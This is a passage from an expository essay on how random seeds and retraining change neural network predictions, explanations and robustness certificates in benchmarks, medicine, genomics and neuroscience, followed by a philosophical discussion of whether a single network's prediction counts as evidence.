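Scores can also conflict about individuals within the same population. Clifton, Collister and colleagues (2022) compared two published scores each for breast cancer, hypertension and dementia in *Assessing agreement between different polygenic risk scores in the UK Biobank*. The two scores for each condition had almost the same overall accuracy, but more than 60% of the people in the top 5% for risk on the first score were not in the top 5% on the second. The scores came from separate studies and used different genetic variants, so the comparison involves more than a change of random seed.

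### Networks that agree and are wrong

On familiar data, the rate at which two networks disagree is often close to their error rate, but disagreement was a poor guide to the photograph classifiers' error rate on ObjectNet. Pairs of ResNet-50 networks disagreed on 16% of ImageNet pictures and 51% of ObjectNet pictures. Part of that rise comes from the choice of objects, since ObjectNet shares only some of ImageNet's classes. On ImageNet pictures from the shared classes, the networks already disagreed 24.5% of the time, so the new angles and settings roughly doubled the rate.

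Anyone who took the 51% as an estimate of error would have expected about half the labels to be right, when only 26% were. The gap between the two rates also has a direct meaning. Two networks agree on a share 1 − D of the pictures, where D is their disagreement rate. If both have error rate e, they can both be right on at most 1 − e. The rest of their agreement must consist of identical mistakes, so

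share of pictures with the same wrong label ≥ (1 − D) − (1 − e) = e − D.

| Networks and pictures | Error | Disagreement | Same wrong label, at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 24.1% | 16.0% | 8% |
| ResNet-50, ObjectNet | 74.1% | 50.9% | 23% |
| BiT, ImageNet | 13.8% | 6.4% | 7% |
| BiT, ObjectNet | 48.0% | 25.3% | 23% |

BiT halved the disagreement on ObjectNet and made far fewer mistakes, but its copies still gave the same wrong label to at least 23% of the pictures, which was also the minimum for ResNet-50. The BiT copies all started from one pretrained network, which probably made them more alike.

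Disagreement can still be a useful warning, because it rose along with error. *Agreement-on-the-Line* (2022) describes a way to use it to estimate accuracy on new data. When researchers plot many networks' accuracy on new data against their accuracy on familiar data, the points often fall along a straight line, after a standard rescaling. The rates at which pairs of networks agree tend to fall along a line with the same slope and height. A researcher can therefore find the accuracy line from unlabelled data and read off a network's likely accuracy. This works in many cases where the networks' accuracies follow a line, but not for linear models and several other kinds of classifier, whose two lines don't match.

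For pretrained networks, whether the method works depends on what the researcher varies. *Predicting the Performance of Foundation Models via Agreement-on-the-Line* (2024) compared lightly fine-tuned copies of a single pretrained model. Varying the random starting weights of the final layer reliably produced matching lines, but varying the order of the data or the choice of examples did not. Fine-tuned copies may therefore agree because they are accurate or because the researcher varied too little.

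### Proofs of robustness

A network's resistance to small changes in its input can also vary with the seed. For some networks, software can prove that changing each pixel of a given picture by up to ε would not change the picture's label. The share of test pictures with such a proof is called certified robustness, and engineers use it as evidence that a network is safe to deploy.

Le and Cao (2026), in *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds*, trained ten small networks on handwritten digits and measured each one's certified robustness on the same 100 pictures. Accuracy averaged 99.5%, with a standard deviation of 0.057 points. At ε = 0.007, certified robustness averaged 54.3%, with a standard deviation of 28.9 points, and the best and worst networks were 83 points apart.

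When the experiment was repeated with networks that detect frost in images of the surface of Mars, the standard deviation was 0.198 points for accuracy and 4.9 to 11.8 points, depending on ε, for certified robustness.

Luck with the test pictures can't explain the digit result, because it could produce a standard deviation of at most 5 points with 100 independent results. When Le and Cao split the pictures in half, the networks that did well on one half also did well on the other, with correlations of at least 0.97. The Mars result is weaker, because at most values of ε the spread was only slightly above what luck alone could produce, and the correlation between halves fell as low as 0.31.

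Two features of the design affect how far these figures apply. Le and Cao stopped training once a network reached a set test accuracy, which makes the accuracies similar by design but may leave the networks different in other respects. The software also had only five minutes per picture, so a missing proof can mean that it ran out of time rather than that the network was fragile. Le and Cao compared the spread they found with the gains of 2 to 10 points in 11 papers on improving certified robustness, none of which gave confidence intervals. Those papers used special training methods that may be more stable, so the comparison is a good reason to rerun the papers' experiments but does not show that the gains were illusory.

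### Larger and pretrained models

Recent tests on larger models have had mixed results. In *Fairness Beyond a Single Run*, Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and Parthasarathy (2026) fine-tuned a speech-recognition model with about 2 billion weights on 460 hours of clearly read English, using six seeds. All six runs began from identical weights, so the seed could affect only the order of the data and dropout. On held-out recordings of the same kind, the word error rate, roughly the number of mistakes per hundred words, differed by 0.04 points between the best and worst runs. On Common Voice, a collection of recordings by volunteers with many accents, it differed by 8.57 points. The run with the lowest error rate on the held-out recordings had the highest on Common Voice.

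The seed also changed which speakers the model served poorly. On another collection of recordings, error rates for Black speakers varied by 4.68 points across seeds. The usual confidence interval, which accounts only for the choice of test recordings, was 1.76 points wide. A researcher who trained the model once and reported that interval would have greatly understated the uncertainty.

The spread was smaller in a model four times the size, with a range of 0.06 points on familiar speech and 2.66 on Common Voice. The larger model had three runs instead of six, and fewer runs tend to give a narrower range, but this would usually account for a factor of about 1.5, whereas the ranges differ by a factor of 3.2. More varied training data also helped. When Ginjala and colleagues added 500 hours of harder recordings, the seed's effect on gaps between groups of speakers shrank on most measures. More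 data of the same kind did not reduce the spread, which was larger with 460 hours of clear speech than with 100.

Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, found that a model's size can change how often its training succeeds. They trained hundreds of small language models to add numbers of up to 35 digits and tested them on 40-digit numbers. At many model sizes the results formed two clusters, with some runs succeeding on the longer numbers and others failing, so an average over seeds would have described hardly any of the models.

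They then replaced the upper layers of two pretrained language models with random weights and retrained each model 80 times on news text mixed with multiple-choice questions. When questions made up 10% of the mix, the runs of the half-billion-weight model split into two groups, one of which never learned to answer in the required format. All runs of the 1.5-billion-weight model learned it, but that model's runs split in the same way when the mix contained fewer questions. Greater size seems to have reduced the data needed for reliable success, so a large model may still be erratic on tasks that its training data barely cover.

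An ordinary test reveals some seed effects in large models, so these effects are not underspecification. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), three fine-tuning runs of a 35-billion-weight model scored 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4. The variation is harder to catch in *Physics of Language Models* (2025), where models with 1.3 billion weights varied greatly across seeds on several benchmarks but stayed relatively stable at predicting the next word of encyclopedia text.

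In medical imaging, how much the random seed used in fine-tuning affects a score depends on the model. *Cracks in Embeddings* (2026) compares pretrained chest X-ray models by a score on which 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Across three more fine-tuning runs with different seeds, two of the models had standard deviations of 0.001 or less, while a third, CheXWorld, had a standard deviation of 0.014. CheXWorld had tied with one of the two stable models at 0.616 in the original run but averaged 0.579 in the repeats.

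A theorem by Cohen-Wang and colleagues suggests that pretraining, which replaces random starting weights with informed ones, should help when the fine-tuning data don't determine the answer, but not when they favour the wrong answer. They tested this by tinting ImageNet pictures. When the test pictures had random tints that were absent from fine-tuning, pretrained networks did much better than their accuracy on ordinary pictures would have predicted. When each tint had matched a particular label during fine-tuning but no longer did in the test, pretraining gave almost no such advantage. Better data did help with this kind of bias. In a hair-colour task, a pretrained network fine-tuned on 64 carefully balanced photographs was more robust than one fine-tuned on the whole of a large, biased collection.

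Scale may also make the remaining mistakes more alike. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), Kim, Garg and colleagues compared the multiple-choice answers of more than 350 language models, most of them from different developers or of different designs. On one leaderboard, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% expected by chance. On a second leaderboard, the figures were 42% and 13%. More accurate models shared wrong answers more often, even after Kim and colleagues controlled for shared developers and similar size. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found the same trend with a different measure, and found that question difficulty explained little of it.

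Mistakes in the answer key could explain some of this overlap, and they make up a growing share of apparent errors as models improve. But if most of the overlap is real, a second strong model would be a less independent check than we might expect from its separate origin.

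## What happened when scientists retrained their own models

Much of the evidence so far comes from benchmarks, the public datasets on which researchers compare methods. Fewer studies have retrained networks built to answer a medical or scientific question. These studies are especially useful because they show whether a finding would change with another seed. Some findings stayed the same, including a few about the brain, but predictions about individual patients and DNA variants often changed, and so did rankings of which inputs matter most.

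### Cancer detection and organ outlines

Bosma, Peeters and colleagues (2023), in *Reproducibility of Training Deep Learning Models for Medical Image Analysis*, retrained five published systems that read medical scans. Three detect or assess cancer and two outline an organ. Each system averages the outputs of 5 or 20 networks. Each time, the researchers retrained all of a system's networks on the same scans but with new starting weights, data order and augmentation.

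They scored cancer detection by the chance that a randomly chosen patient with cancer gets a higher risk score than a randomly chosen patient without it. They scored outlines with the Dice score, which is twice the area or volume that two outlines share, divided by the sum of their sizes. A perfect result is 1 on both measures.

| Task | Retrainings | Mean score | Best run minus worst (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
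| Prostate cancer on MRI | 7 | 0.895 | 2.3 |
| Pancreatic cancer on CT | 7 | 0.903 | 3.8 |
| Lung nodule malignancy on CT | 10 | 0.913 | 1.7 |
| Outlining the prostate on MRI | 7 | 0.874 | 1.9 |
| Outlining the pancreas on CT | 7 | 0.815 | 0.2 |

Gaps of two to four points are large enough to decide which of two methods looks better. Researchers usually check such a comparison with a paired bootstrap, which redraws the test patients many times and counts how often one system still beats the other. Bosma and colleagues used it to compare copies of the same cancer system. Since both copies in each pair came from the same method, the test should have found a significant difference at the 5% level about 5% of the time. It found one in 26 of 174 comparisons, or 15%. The 15% is a rough estimate because the comparisons involve only 24 trained systems and count each pair in both directions.

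The bootstrap estimates whether one trained system would beat another on more patients of the same kind. Researchers usually want to know whether the winner's method would win again after retraining, which the bootstrap can't show because two trained copies of the same system can differ in quality. A test that compares several retrainings of each method avoids this problem, and in simulations it gave false alarms 4.7% of the time. But it requires training each system perhaps five to ten times, and training most of these systems once took about 180 hours on a graphics processor.

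Retraining can also change competition rankings. Bosma and colleagues simulated retraining every entry in an international contest on prostate cancer detection, assuming that each entry's performance would vary as much as their own system's. The leading entry came first again only 38% of the time.

Pancreas outlines barely changed in quality, while prostate outlines varied about as much as the cancer scores. The researchers suggest this is because the prostate MRI scans have lower resolution, so including or leaving out one slice changes the outline more. They also warn that the hand-drawn pancreas outlines in the test set were poor, which makes the stable pancreas score less reassuring.

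### Conflicting labels for the same patient

Those scores are averages over many patients. In *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models*, Lockfisch, Schwethelm and colleagues (2025) looked at the labels that networks gave to individual images. They trained 1,500 networks, 50 for each combination of dataset and network design. Each set of 50 started from the same pretrained network and received the data in the same order, differing only in the random starting weights of the last layer.

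These are the results for one of the designs, EfficientNetB2:

| Images | Training images | Average error | Labels on which two copies disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blood cells | 11,959 | 0.9% | 0.6% |
| Abdominal CT | 34,561 | 6.4% | 4.1% |
| Retinal scans | 97,477 | 11.9% | 4.7% |
| Chest X-rays | 223,414 | about 17% | 2.7% |
| Breast ultrasound | 546 | 11.5% | 10.6% |

A 10.6% disagreement rate between two copies can still affect a large share of patients. For breast ultrasound, half of the test images got a conflicting label from at least one of the 50 copies. The lowest share was 1.2%, for blood cell images labeled by a network of another design. Like ambiguity, this share depends on the number of copies and is not the chance that one retraining would change a label.

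The chest X-rays show why a low disagreement rate can mislead. The copies agreed on about 97% of labels but were wrong on about 17%. Each label is a yes or a no, so by the formula for two-label problems, both copies in a pair must have been wrong together on at least 15% of labels. A hospital that retrained this network would see few labels change and would learn little about the network's mistakes.

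Lockfisch and colleagues call the copies equally valid because their accuracies were statistically indistinguishable, with two exceptions among the 1,000 networks in the main experiment. For breast ultrasound, however, this is partly because the test set had only 156 images. The best EfficientNetB2 copy had an error rate of 7.1%, and another copy would have needed an error rate of 17.9% to count as worse, so some of the copies may really have been worse.

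On the 8,825 abdominal CT test images, the researchers also used a more sensitive test, which counts only the images that one network gets right and the other gets wrong. For a design called ConvNeXt, 67% of the copies were indistinguishable from the first one trained, but only 12% were indistinguishable from the best one. The second comparison exaggerates the differences because the best of 50 copies scored highest partly by luck. Even so, a choice between copies is not always arbitrary when the test set is large.

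### Which genes a cancer network relies on

Retraining can also change what scientists conclude about mechanism. P-NET is a network whose internal units stand for genes and biological pathways and are connected only where biologists have recorded a relationship. Its designers trained it on genetic data from 1,013 prostate cancer patients to distinguish metastatic cancers from primary ones. They then gave each unit an importance score to find genes and pathways involved in metastasis.

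Esser-Skala and Fortelny (2023), in *Reliable interpretability of biology-inspired deep neural networks*, reproduced the published importance scores with the original seeds, then trained 50 more copies with other seeds. The copies predicted metastasis about as well as the original. Many units kept similar importance scores, but a considerable number had published scores that were inconsistent with those of the copies. In the fifth and sixth layers, the unit that ranked first in the published network ranked second in the copies. This is a modest change, and the network's designers had concentrated on the first layer, which contains the genes.

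A second network, DTox, was far less stable. It uses the proteins a compound is likely to bind to predict whether the compound is toxic. When Esser-Skala and Fortelny retrained it 50 times, the correlation between two copies' importance scores ranged from 0.98 to −0.98, at which point one copy's scores were almost the reverse of the other's.

They also found that importance scores can be stable because of the network's wiring rather than anything it learned from the data. They randomly shuffled the labels in the P-NET data, so that there was nothing real to learn, and trained 51 networks. Accuracy fell to the level of guessing, but the importance scores were again similar across networks, and they had a correlation of 0.48 with the scores from the real data. Units that many inputs can reach tend to get high scores whatever the labels are, and retraining doesn't change the wiring.

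To correct for this, the researchers subtracted the shuffled-label scores from the real ones. The androgen receptor gene, which has a well-established role in prostate cancer, kept a strongly positive score. So did MDM4, which P-NET's designers had followed up with experiments. The score of TP53, a gene involved in many processes, became negative. Its high score in P-NET was therefore not evidence that it has a role in metastasis, though it may still have one.

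The correction also made the results more specific to each disease. When Esser-Skala and Fortelny trained P-NET on four kinds of cancer, the raw importance scores for different cancers correlated at 0.55 to 0.83, which suggests that the scores mostly reflected the shared wiring. After correction, the correlations were between −0.02 and 0.47. They also reviewed 25 networks of this type and found that such checks were rare. One study had trained replicates, and the DTox study had compared its results with those from shuffled labels.

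### The same label for different reasons

Two networks can agree on a label and still rely on different inputs. *Agree to Disagree* (2021), a study written with healthcare in mind, found that networks of identical design learned different features when the seed, the order of the data or the dropout rate changed. Support vector machines, an older kind of classifier, did not have this problem. Summers and Dinneen likewise found that the linear classifiers they tested were stable.

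Apicella and colleagues examined this with their pools of 100 networks. For each input they took pairs of near-best networks that gave the same label and ranked the input features by their importance to each network. They then calculated

overlap = (features in both top-k lists) / k,

where k was 5% to 25% of all the features. Two unrelated lists of the top 10% would have an overlap of 0.1 on average. On tables of measurements, networks with different starting weights generally had the least overlap. Networks that differed only in data order or dropout relied on more similar features. On images, the source of randomness mattered less. The pattern was much the same for all four methods of scoring importance that they tried.

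Apicella and colleagues caution that low overlap does not prove that two networks work by different mechanisms, because importance scores only indirectly describe what a network does.

The scoring method can itself be unstable. One of the most widely used, SHAP, measures how much the prediction changes when a feature becomes known. Let v(A) be the average prediction when the features in a set A have the patient's values and the program fills in the others from a background sample of people. With only two features,

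importance of feature 1 = ½[v(1) − v(none)] + ½[v(1 and 2) − v(2)].

Suppose a network predicts a 20% risk of diabetes on average, 50% given the patient's blood sugar, 30% given only the patient's age, and 70% given both. Blood sugar raises the prediction by 30 points when added first and by 40 when added after age, so its score is the average, 35 points. Age raises it by 10 points when added first and by 20 when added second, so its score is 15. Together the scores account for the rise from 20% to 70%. Each additional feature doubles the number of combinations, so software often uses only some of them, along with a limited background sample. A different random sample gives somewhat different scores for the same network and patient.

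Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, separated the instability that comes from retraining a model from the instability that comes from rerunning SHAP. They first retrained their models, which included neural networks and decision trees, with new seeds while keeping the SHAP settings fixed. They then kept one trained model and reran SHAP five times with new background samples of 100 people. Retraining generally changed the explanations more than rerunning SHAP did on the two small datasets, which covered 392 and 988 people, but rerunning SHAP changed them more on two datasets of about 45,000 people. The software did not let them control all of SHAP's internal sampling, so the variation between SHAP runs may not come from the background samples alone.

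The sampling effect could be large. For a neural network trained on the credit records of 45,000 people, two runs of SHAP on the same trained network and the same person gave different top features 43% of the time. A better sampling method reduced this to 32%. The results probably differed because several features had similar scores, so a small change could reorder them. Even high-confidence predictions sometimes had unstable explanations.

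Replacing the background sample with a few representative averages made the rankings much more repeatable. But for the same credit data, the top three features then differed substantially from the full-background results in 78% to 90% of comparisons. As with P-NET's wiring, the fixed choice that made the results repeatable also influenced them. If a top-ranked feature changes after retraining, a chemist or biologist can rerun SHAP on the old network to check whether the network or the sampling is responsible.

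### The effect of a DNA variant

Geneticists use networks to predict how DNA controls gene activity. Bajwa, Rastogi and colleagues trained five copies of one such network, Basenji2, on the same data with different random seeds (*Characterizing uncertainty in predictions of genomic sequence-to-activity models*, 2023). Basenji2 takes in about 131,000 letters of DNA and predicts 5,313 kinds of laboratory measurement along the sequence.

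The copies agreed closely on parts of the human reference genome that the researchers had held out of training. For every type of measurement, the median correlation between two copies was above 0.9. But geneticists often want to predict the effect of a single changed letter, so they run the network on the sequence with and without the change and subtract one output from the other. Two copies may both predict a gene activity of about 100 and still disagree on whether a variant raises it to 101 or lowers it to 99. Basenji2 was also trained only on the reference genome, so its training data contained no examples of how people's DNA differs.

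Bajwa and colleagues tested the copies on variants that earlier studies had linked to higher or lower activity of a particular gene. The copies had only to predict the direction of the effect:

| Predictions of the five copies | Share of variants |
|---|---|
| All correct | 29% |
| All wrong | 16% |
| In conflict | 55% |

If the copies had guessed independently, all five would have agreed on about 6% of the variants. They agreed on 45%, so they had learned something in common. But their unanimous predictions were right only about 65% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, so unanimity was weak evidence about any one variant.

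The researchers also predicted gene activity from people's own genomes. For each of 3,259 genes, they checked whether people with higher predicted activity also had higher measured activity. For 67% of the genes, the correlation was positive for some copies and negative for others. Earlier work had found the same kind of contradiction between networks of different designs. Retraining a single design produces the same pattern, so the contradictions need not come from differences in design. For the genes on which the copies disagreed most, they usually also based their predictions on different variants.

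A claim about location can be more stable than one about size or direction. *Genome annotation across species using deep convolutional neural networks* describes 30 networks trained to find where genes start, all with the same positive examples but each with its own random selection of negative ones. On human chromosome 21, almost all of them predicted a peak at the start of a gene called DIP2A, although the lowest and highest predictions were far apart. A biologist looking for the peak would have found it with almost any of these networks, but one counting predictions above a fixed threshold could have got different totals from different networks.

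Some geneticists were routinely retraining their models by 2017. For *Deep generative models of genetic variation capture mutation effects*, published that year, the researchers fitted their model five times to each protein family to check reproducibility and to combine the five predictions.

### A network model of fruit-fly courtship

Neuroscientists sometimes train a network to behave like an animal and then study the network to learn about the animal's brain. In *Mapping model units to visual neurons reveals population code for social behaviour* (2024), Cowley, Calhoun and colleagues did this for male fruit flies, which chase and sing to females they see. Visual information reaches a fly's central brain through a limited set of neuron types. Earlier research had suggested that each type detects one visual feature and drives one behaviour.

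The researchers silenced these neurons in 23 groups of males, mostly one type per group, and recorded their courtship. Their network has a narrow layer of 23 units, one for each group. When they trained it on data from a fly with silenced neurons, they set the matching unit to zero. The network then had to predict the fly's remaining behavior from the other units, which tied each unit to the role of the neurons it represented. Results from the trained network suggest that courtship depends on combinations of neuron types, including types known to help flies escape predators.

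Cowley and colleagues trained the network ten times with different starting weights and data orders. Some predictions differed between runs, but all ten networks predicted that the flies' behaviour depended on combinations of neuron types. The training method also made predictions of neural activity more consistent between runs than training with random units silenced or with none silenced.

The more detailed results have less support. For example, the finding that a neuron type called LC31 contributes to song comes from the single run that best predicted behaviour and neural activity. The researchers acknowledge this and point to comparisons between runs as a way to judge each connection. They analysed one run partly for simplicity and partly because some analyses, such as switching off units one after another, work only on a single network.

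They also had evidence from real flies, which retraining could not supply. They recorded from five of the neuron types in living flies, and the network's units partly matched the responses even though the network had never been trained on neural data. A wiring diagram of a fly brain showed that 60% of the neuron types feeding into these visual neurons connect to two or more types of them, as the combination theory predicts. But the diagram comes from a female, so it may lack connections that matter for male courtship.

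Variation between runs can be useful in this kind of work. *A neural network walks into a lab* (2020) suggests using networks with different starting weights or training examples to model differences between people. For that purpose, the networks should disagree about as much as people do.

### Why some results survived retraining

High accuracy explains some of the stable cases. The blood-cell networks made so few mistakes that they could almost never disagree. Lockfisch and colleagues tested this explanation by replacing a small network with one that had nearly four times as many weights. On retinal scans and breast ultrasound, average accuracy rose by 4.4 points, and the share of images on which all 50 copies agreed rose by 10 and 13 points. On the other three datasets, accuracy and agreement hardly changed. The larger network therefore seems to have increased agreement only where it made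 fewer mistakes.

Effect size also matters, since the five copies of Basenji2 tended to predict larger effects for variants whose direction they agreed on. *From Parallels to Divergence* (2026), a study of how language models learn grammar, trained three models with different seeds and compared them under 3,264 conditions. On its learning score, which runs from 0 to 1, the median gap between the highest and lowest model was 0.02, or about one percentage point of accuracy for models well above chance. In a tenth of the conditions the gap was at least 0.16, or about eight points, so a claim about a single condition could still depend on the seed. The score also compresses differences near chance, which makes conditions where the models learned little look more stable than they are.

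Another factor is how tightly training determines what happens inside the network. Neuroscientists often compare networks with brains by representational similarity, which measures how alike the responses are to each pair of pictures or other stimuli. *A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks* (2018) proves that two networks trained on the same data must have identical similarity patterns if each solves the task with the smallest possible weights, though their individual units can still behave differently. Networks that start from large random weights need not share even the similarity pattern. This may help explain why a claim about a whole layer can survive retraining when a claim about one unit does not. In the fly network, setting chosen units to zero constrained the network further, but only for neurons whose silencing visibly changed the fly's behaviour.

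*Untrained CNNs Exceed Backpropagation in V1 Alignment at High Evaluation Resolution* (2026) compared human brain scans with the similarity patterns of image networks trained with several learning rules, using five seeds for each rule. In V1, the first visual area of the cortex, an untrained network matched the brain better than one trained in the standard way. The difference was 0.031, while the standard deviation across seeds was at most 0.006, so retraining did not change the order.

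The difference was just as consistent across seeds in a later visual area that helps people recognise objects, where all five networks trained in the standard way matched the brain better than any of the five untrained ones. But the result also depended on which pictures the volunteers had seen in the scanner. When the researchers accounted for that, the 95% interval for the difference ran from 0.014 in favour of the trained networks to 0.004 in favour of the untrained ones, and they left the comparison unresolved.

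## Whether a prediction that changes with retraining can count as evidence

A geneticist who had trained only one copy of Basenji2 would have had a definite answer for every DNA variant, with no sign that five copies would conflict on more than half of them. Cases like this suggest a sceptical argument with two premises:

1. Evidence for a claim should not depend on choices that have nothing to do with whether the claim is true.
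2. A trained network's answer about one input can depend on its random seed, and the choice of seed has nothing to do with that input.

If both premises hold, one network's answer is weak evidence about the input on its own. It helps to quantify how weak before testing the premises.

### What one label is worth

The likelihood ratio compares how probable a piece of evidence is if a claim is true with how probable it is if the claim is false:

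likelihood ratio = P(evidence if the claim is true) / P(evidence if the claim is false).

It determines how far the evidence should move the odds:

odds afterwards = odds beforehand × likelihood ratio.

A ratio of 1 leaves the odds where they were.

In this invented example, a laboratory has 1,000 molecules that block an enzyme ("active") and 1,000 that do not, none of them used in training. Each network it trains gives the label "active" to 80% of the active molecules and 20% of the inactive ones. A single "active" label therefore has a likelihood ratio of 0.8/0.2 = 4. The laboratory then trains ten networks with different seeds and counts how many of them label each molecule active:

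| Networks giving the label "active" | Active molecules | Inactive molecules | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 10 | 500 | 50 | 10 |
| 7 to 9 | 270 | 50 | 5.4 |
| 6 | 60 | 40 | 1.5 |
| 5 | 30 | 30 | 1 |
| 4 or fewer | 140 | 830 | 0.17 |

Suppose a chemist thinks a new molecule has a 20% chance of being active. If one network labels it active, the chance rises to 50%. If ten separately trained networks all label it active, the chance rises to 71%. If six label it active and four inactive, the chance is only 27%, slightly above the original 20%.

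The single label still provided some evidence. Its ratio of 4 is a fair average over molecules on which the networks agree and molecules on which they split, but a chemist with one network cannot tell which kind this molecule is. Training nine more networks shows whether they agree on it, and therefore whether the evidence is stronger or weaker than the first label suggested.

Networks trained on the same molecules share many of their mistakes, so multiplying the ratios as if the ten networks were independent overstates the evidence. For unanimous networks, the product is 4¹⁰, or about a million, when the true ratio is 10. For the 6–4 split, it is 4⁶/4⁴ = 16, four times the ratio for a single label, when the true ratio is 1.5. If every retraining mislabels the same 5% of inactive molecules, the ratio for unanimous agreement can never exceed 1/0.05 = 20, however many networks the laboratory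 trains.

Real ratios can be even lower. The five copies of Basenji2 were all correct on 29% of variants and all wrong on 16%. If variants that raise gene activity are as common as those that lower it, and equally hard to predict, a unanimous prediction has a likelihood ratio of about 1.8.

### Repairing the premises

Taken literally, the first premise rules out too much evidence, including opinion polls. A poll's result depends on which people the pollsters happened to reach, which has nothing to do with how the country will vote. The poll is still evidence because statisticians know roughly how much the result would vary with a different sample. A more defensible premise is that researchers should either show that an irrelevant choice makes no difference or include its effect in the stated uncertainty.

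Scorzato (2024), in *Reliability and Interpretability in Science and Deep Learning*, reaches a similar position by counting as a model's assumptions everything needed to reproduce its output. Physicists and statisticians often use Markov chain Monte Carlo, a method that explores possible solutions with random numbers. They can seldom prove that it will settle on a stable answer, but working rules and diagnostic checks show fairly accurately when it has. The particular random numbers then don't matter, so nobody has to list them as assumptions. Researchers have not found comparably simple rules for deep networks, so Scorzato counts the starting weights and the training data as assumptions too. On this view, the assumptions behind a network's prediction that a molecule blocks an enzyme include an arbitrary random seed.

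This criticism applies to individual labels much more than to averages, since Jordan found that a network's overall accuracy hardly depends on its seed.

The second premise is true, but only because of the word "can". Separately trained networks often disagree mainly on a minority of inputs, and the seed hardly matters for the rest. It is hard to tell the two kinds of input apart without retraining. A network's stated probability is an unreliable guide, since Scorzato points out that these probabilities tend to become more overconfident as inputs depart further from the training data. Networks also assign probabilities above 99% to the wrong labels for adversarial examples, which are images altered so slightly that people cannot see the change.

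With these corrections, the argument supports the more limited conclusion that a single network's prediction is evidence of unknown strength, and that for some inputs it provides almost no evidence.

### The case for trusting a tested instrument

A defender of neural networks can argue that their predictions should count as evidence on the same terms as blood tests. Doctors rely on blood tests without tracing every chemical reaction, provided they know how often the tests are wrong. A trained network is likewise a fixed function, and its developers have measured its error rate. Training with another random seed would have produced a different network, but thermometers also vary slightly in manufacture, and that variation does not make a calibrated one untrustworthy.

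This reply rests on reliabilism, the view that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that tends to produce true beliefs. The philosopher Alvin Goldman illustrates it with an espresso machine. A good cup makes it more likely that the next one will be good if the machine is reliable, but not if an unreliable machine made it by luck. Durán and Formanek (2018), in *Grounds for trust*, apply the idea to computer simulations, which take far too many steps for anyone to check. Durán and Formanek argue that scientists can be justified in believing a simulation's results without checking every step, if they have good reasons to think the simulation is reliable.

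Their account asks for much more than a good score. They list four sources of reliability:

- tests that the program solves its equations correctly and that its results match measurements;
- agreement among models with different structures;
- a record of earlier successes and failures;
- expert knowledge, which they consider weak on its own.

Each source must in turn be reliable. In one of their examples, a simulation of how neighbourhoods become segregated starts from a random arrangement of residents. If the random number generator is faulty, researchers cannot trust the result, even if the rest of the program is sound.

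*Beyond transparency* (Durán 2025) extends the account to machine learning and denies that high accuracy is enough. Its main example is a network that Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang trained in 2016 on about 1,850 identity photographs to separate people convicted of or wanted for crimes from everyone else. The network scored 0.954 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. When Wu and Zhang assigned the labels at random and retrained it, accuracy fell to 48%, which suggested that it had not simply memorised the photographs. Accuracy stayed as high as before when they changed the network's design and retrained it. Durán argues that the network's output still wouldn't justify believing that someone is a criminal, since accuracy can come from the choice of data and settings, and no scientific knowledge links facial features to crime.

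Durán may go too far in separating accuracy from justification. If a classifier were right about 95% of new people of every kind, it would be hard to deny that its labels were evidence. The better objection is that 1,850 photographs from particular sources cannot establish such accuracy. Either way, the example shows that a result can stay the same after retraining and still deserve little belief.

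Reliabilism gives weaker support for trusting a single network than it first appears to. A reliabilist can accept stability under retraining as one more sign of a reliable process and treat instability as a warning. If only six retrainings in ten give a molecule the correct label, a correct label from one of them looks largely like luck.

### Why an average error rate may not fit the case

An error rate is an average over a group of inputs, so it can badly mislead a scientist who is asking about one of them. In the invented laboratory, each network was wrong on 20% of molecules overall. But the networks were wrong on 50 of the 550 molecules that all ten labelled active, or 9%. On the 100 molecules that six networks labelled active and four labelled inactive, a randomly chosen network was wrong 48% of the time, more than twice the average.

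A thermometer's error usually changes gradually with temperature, so checks at a few temperatures indicate how accurate it will be between them. But a network's error can change completely between two inputs that look the same to a person, as adversarial examples show. A test set therefore gives a good estimate of how often the network will be wrong, but much less information about which inputs it will get wrong.

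Philosophers have long known a general form of this difficulty, called the reference class problem. In 1949 Hans Reichenbach observed that finding the probability of a single event requires first placing it in a class of similar events, and that different classes give different probabilities. *Reconciling Individual Probability Forecasts* (2022) illustrates the problem with the task of estimating Alice's chance of dying within a year. One could use the death rate among people like her, but she belongs to many groups, each with its own death rate. The paper describes predictive multiplicity as closely related to this problem. Two equally accurate networks can give Alice different risks, much as two reasonable choices of group can. *Reconciling Predictive Multiplicity in Practice* (2025) notes that the difficulty also arises when researchers estimate how much a treatment helps different groups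 of people.

Retraining lets researchers group molecules by how much the networks disagree about them, such as those on which ten networks split 6 to 4. The error rate for such a group is usually more relevant to a prediction than the overall error rate. But the same molecule may also belong to a chemical family that the laboratory has never tested, and the networks' error rate for that family could be quite different.

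*A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions* (2026) argues that the reference class problem is not really a problem, because people construct probabilities with models and need not look for the one true probability of each event. This removes the philosophical puzzle, but a chemist still has to decide which number to act on. Someone who knows about the 6–4 split has no good reason to ignore it and use the 20% average.

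The defence from known error rates works well when the question concerns an average. A laboratory that plans to test 500 of the molecules its network labels active can use the network's record to estimate how many will prove active, even if a network trained from another seed would have labelled different ones. The defence is much weaker when a paper reports a finding about one molecule.

### When agreement confirms a result

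Another reply to the sceptic is to train several networks and believe what they agree on. Scientists have long reasoned this way about other kinds of models. Because every model in population biology contains false simplifications, Levins (1966), in *The Strategy of Model Building in Population Biology*, proposed studying a problem with several models that share a biological assumption but simplify the rest in different ways. If all the models give a similar result, it probably comes from the shared assumption, because the simplifications differ.

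This practice is called robustness analysis. *Robustness, Reliability, and Overdetermination* (Wimsatt, 1981) places it in a longer tradition of using several methods to "triangulate" on the same phenomenon. The paper opens with the philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce, who wanted reasoning to resemble a cable of many thin fibres instead of a chain, which fails at its weakest link.

Retrained networks often fail for the same reason, which weakens the evidence their agreement provides. They share their training data, architecture and loss, so they may all make the same mistake, as the storm-forecasting networks did.

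Durán and Formanek follow the philosopher Michael Weisberg, who requires the models in a robustness analysis to differ substantially in structure and does not count changes to parameters or starting conditions. By this standard, ten networks that differ only in their random seeds are one model run ten times.

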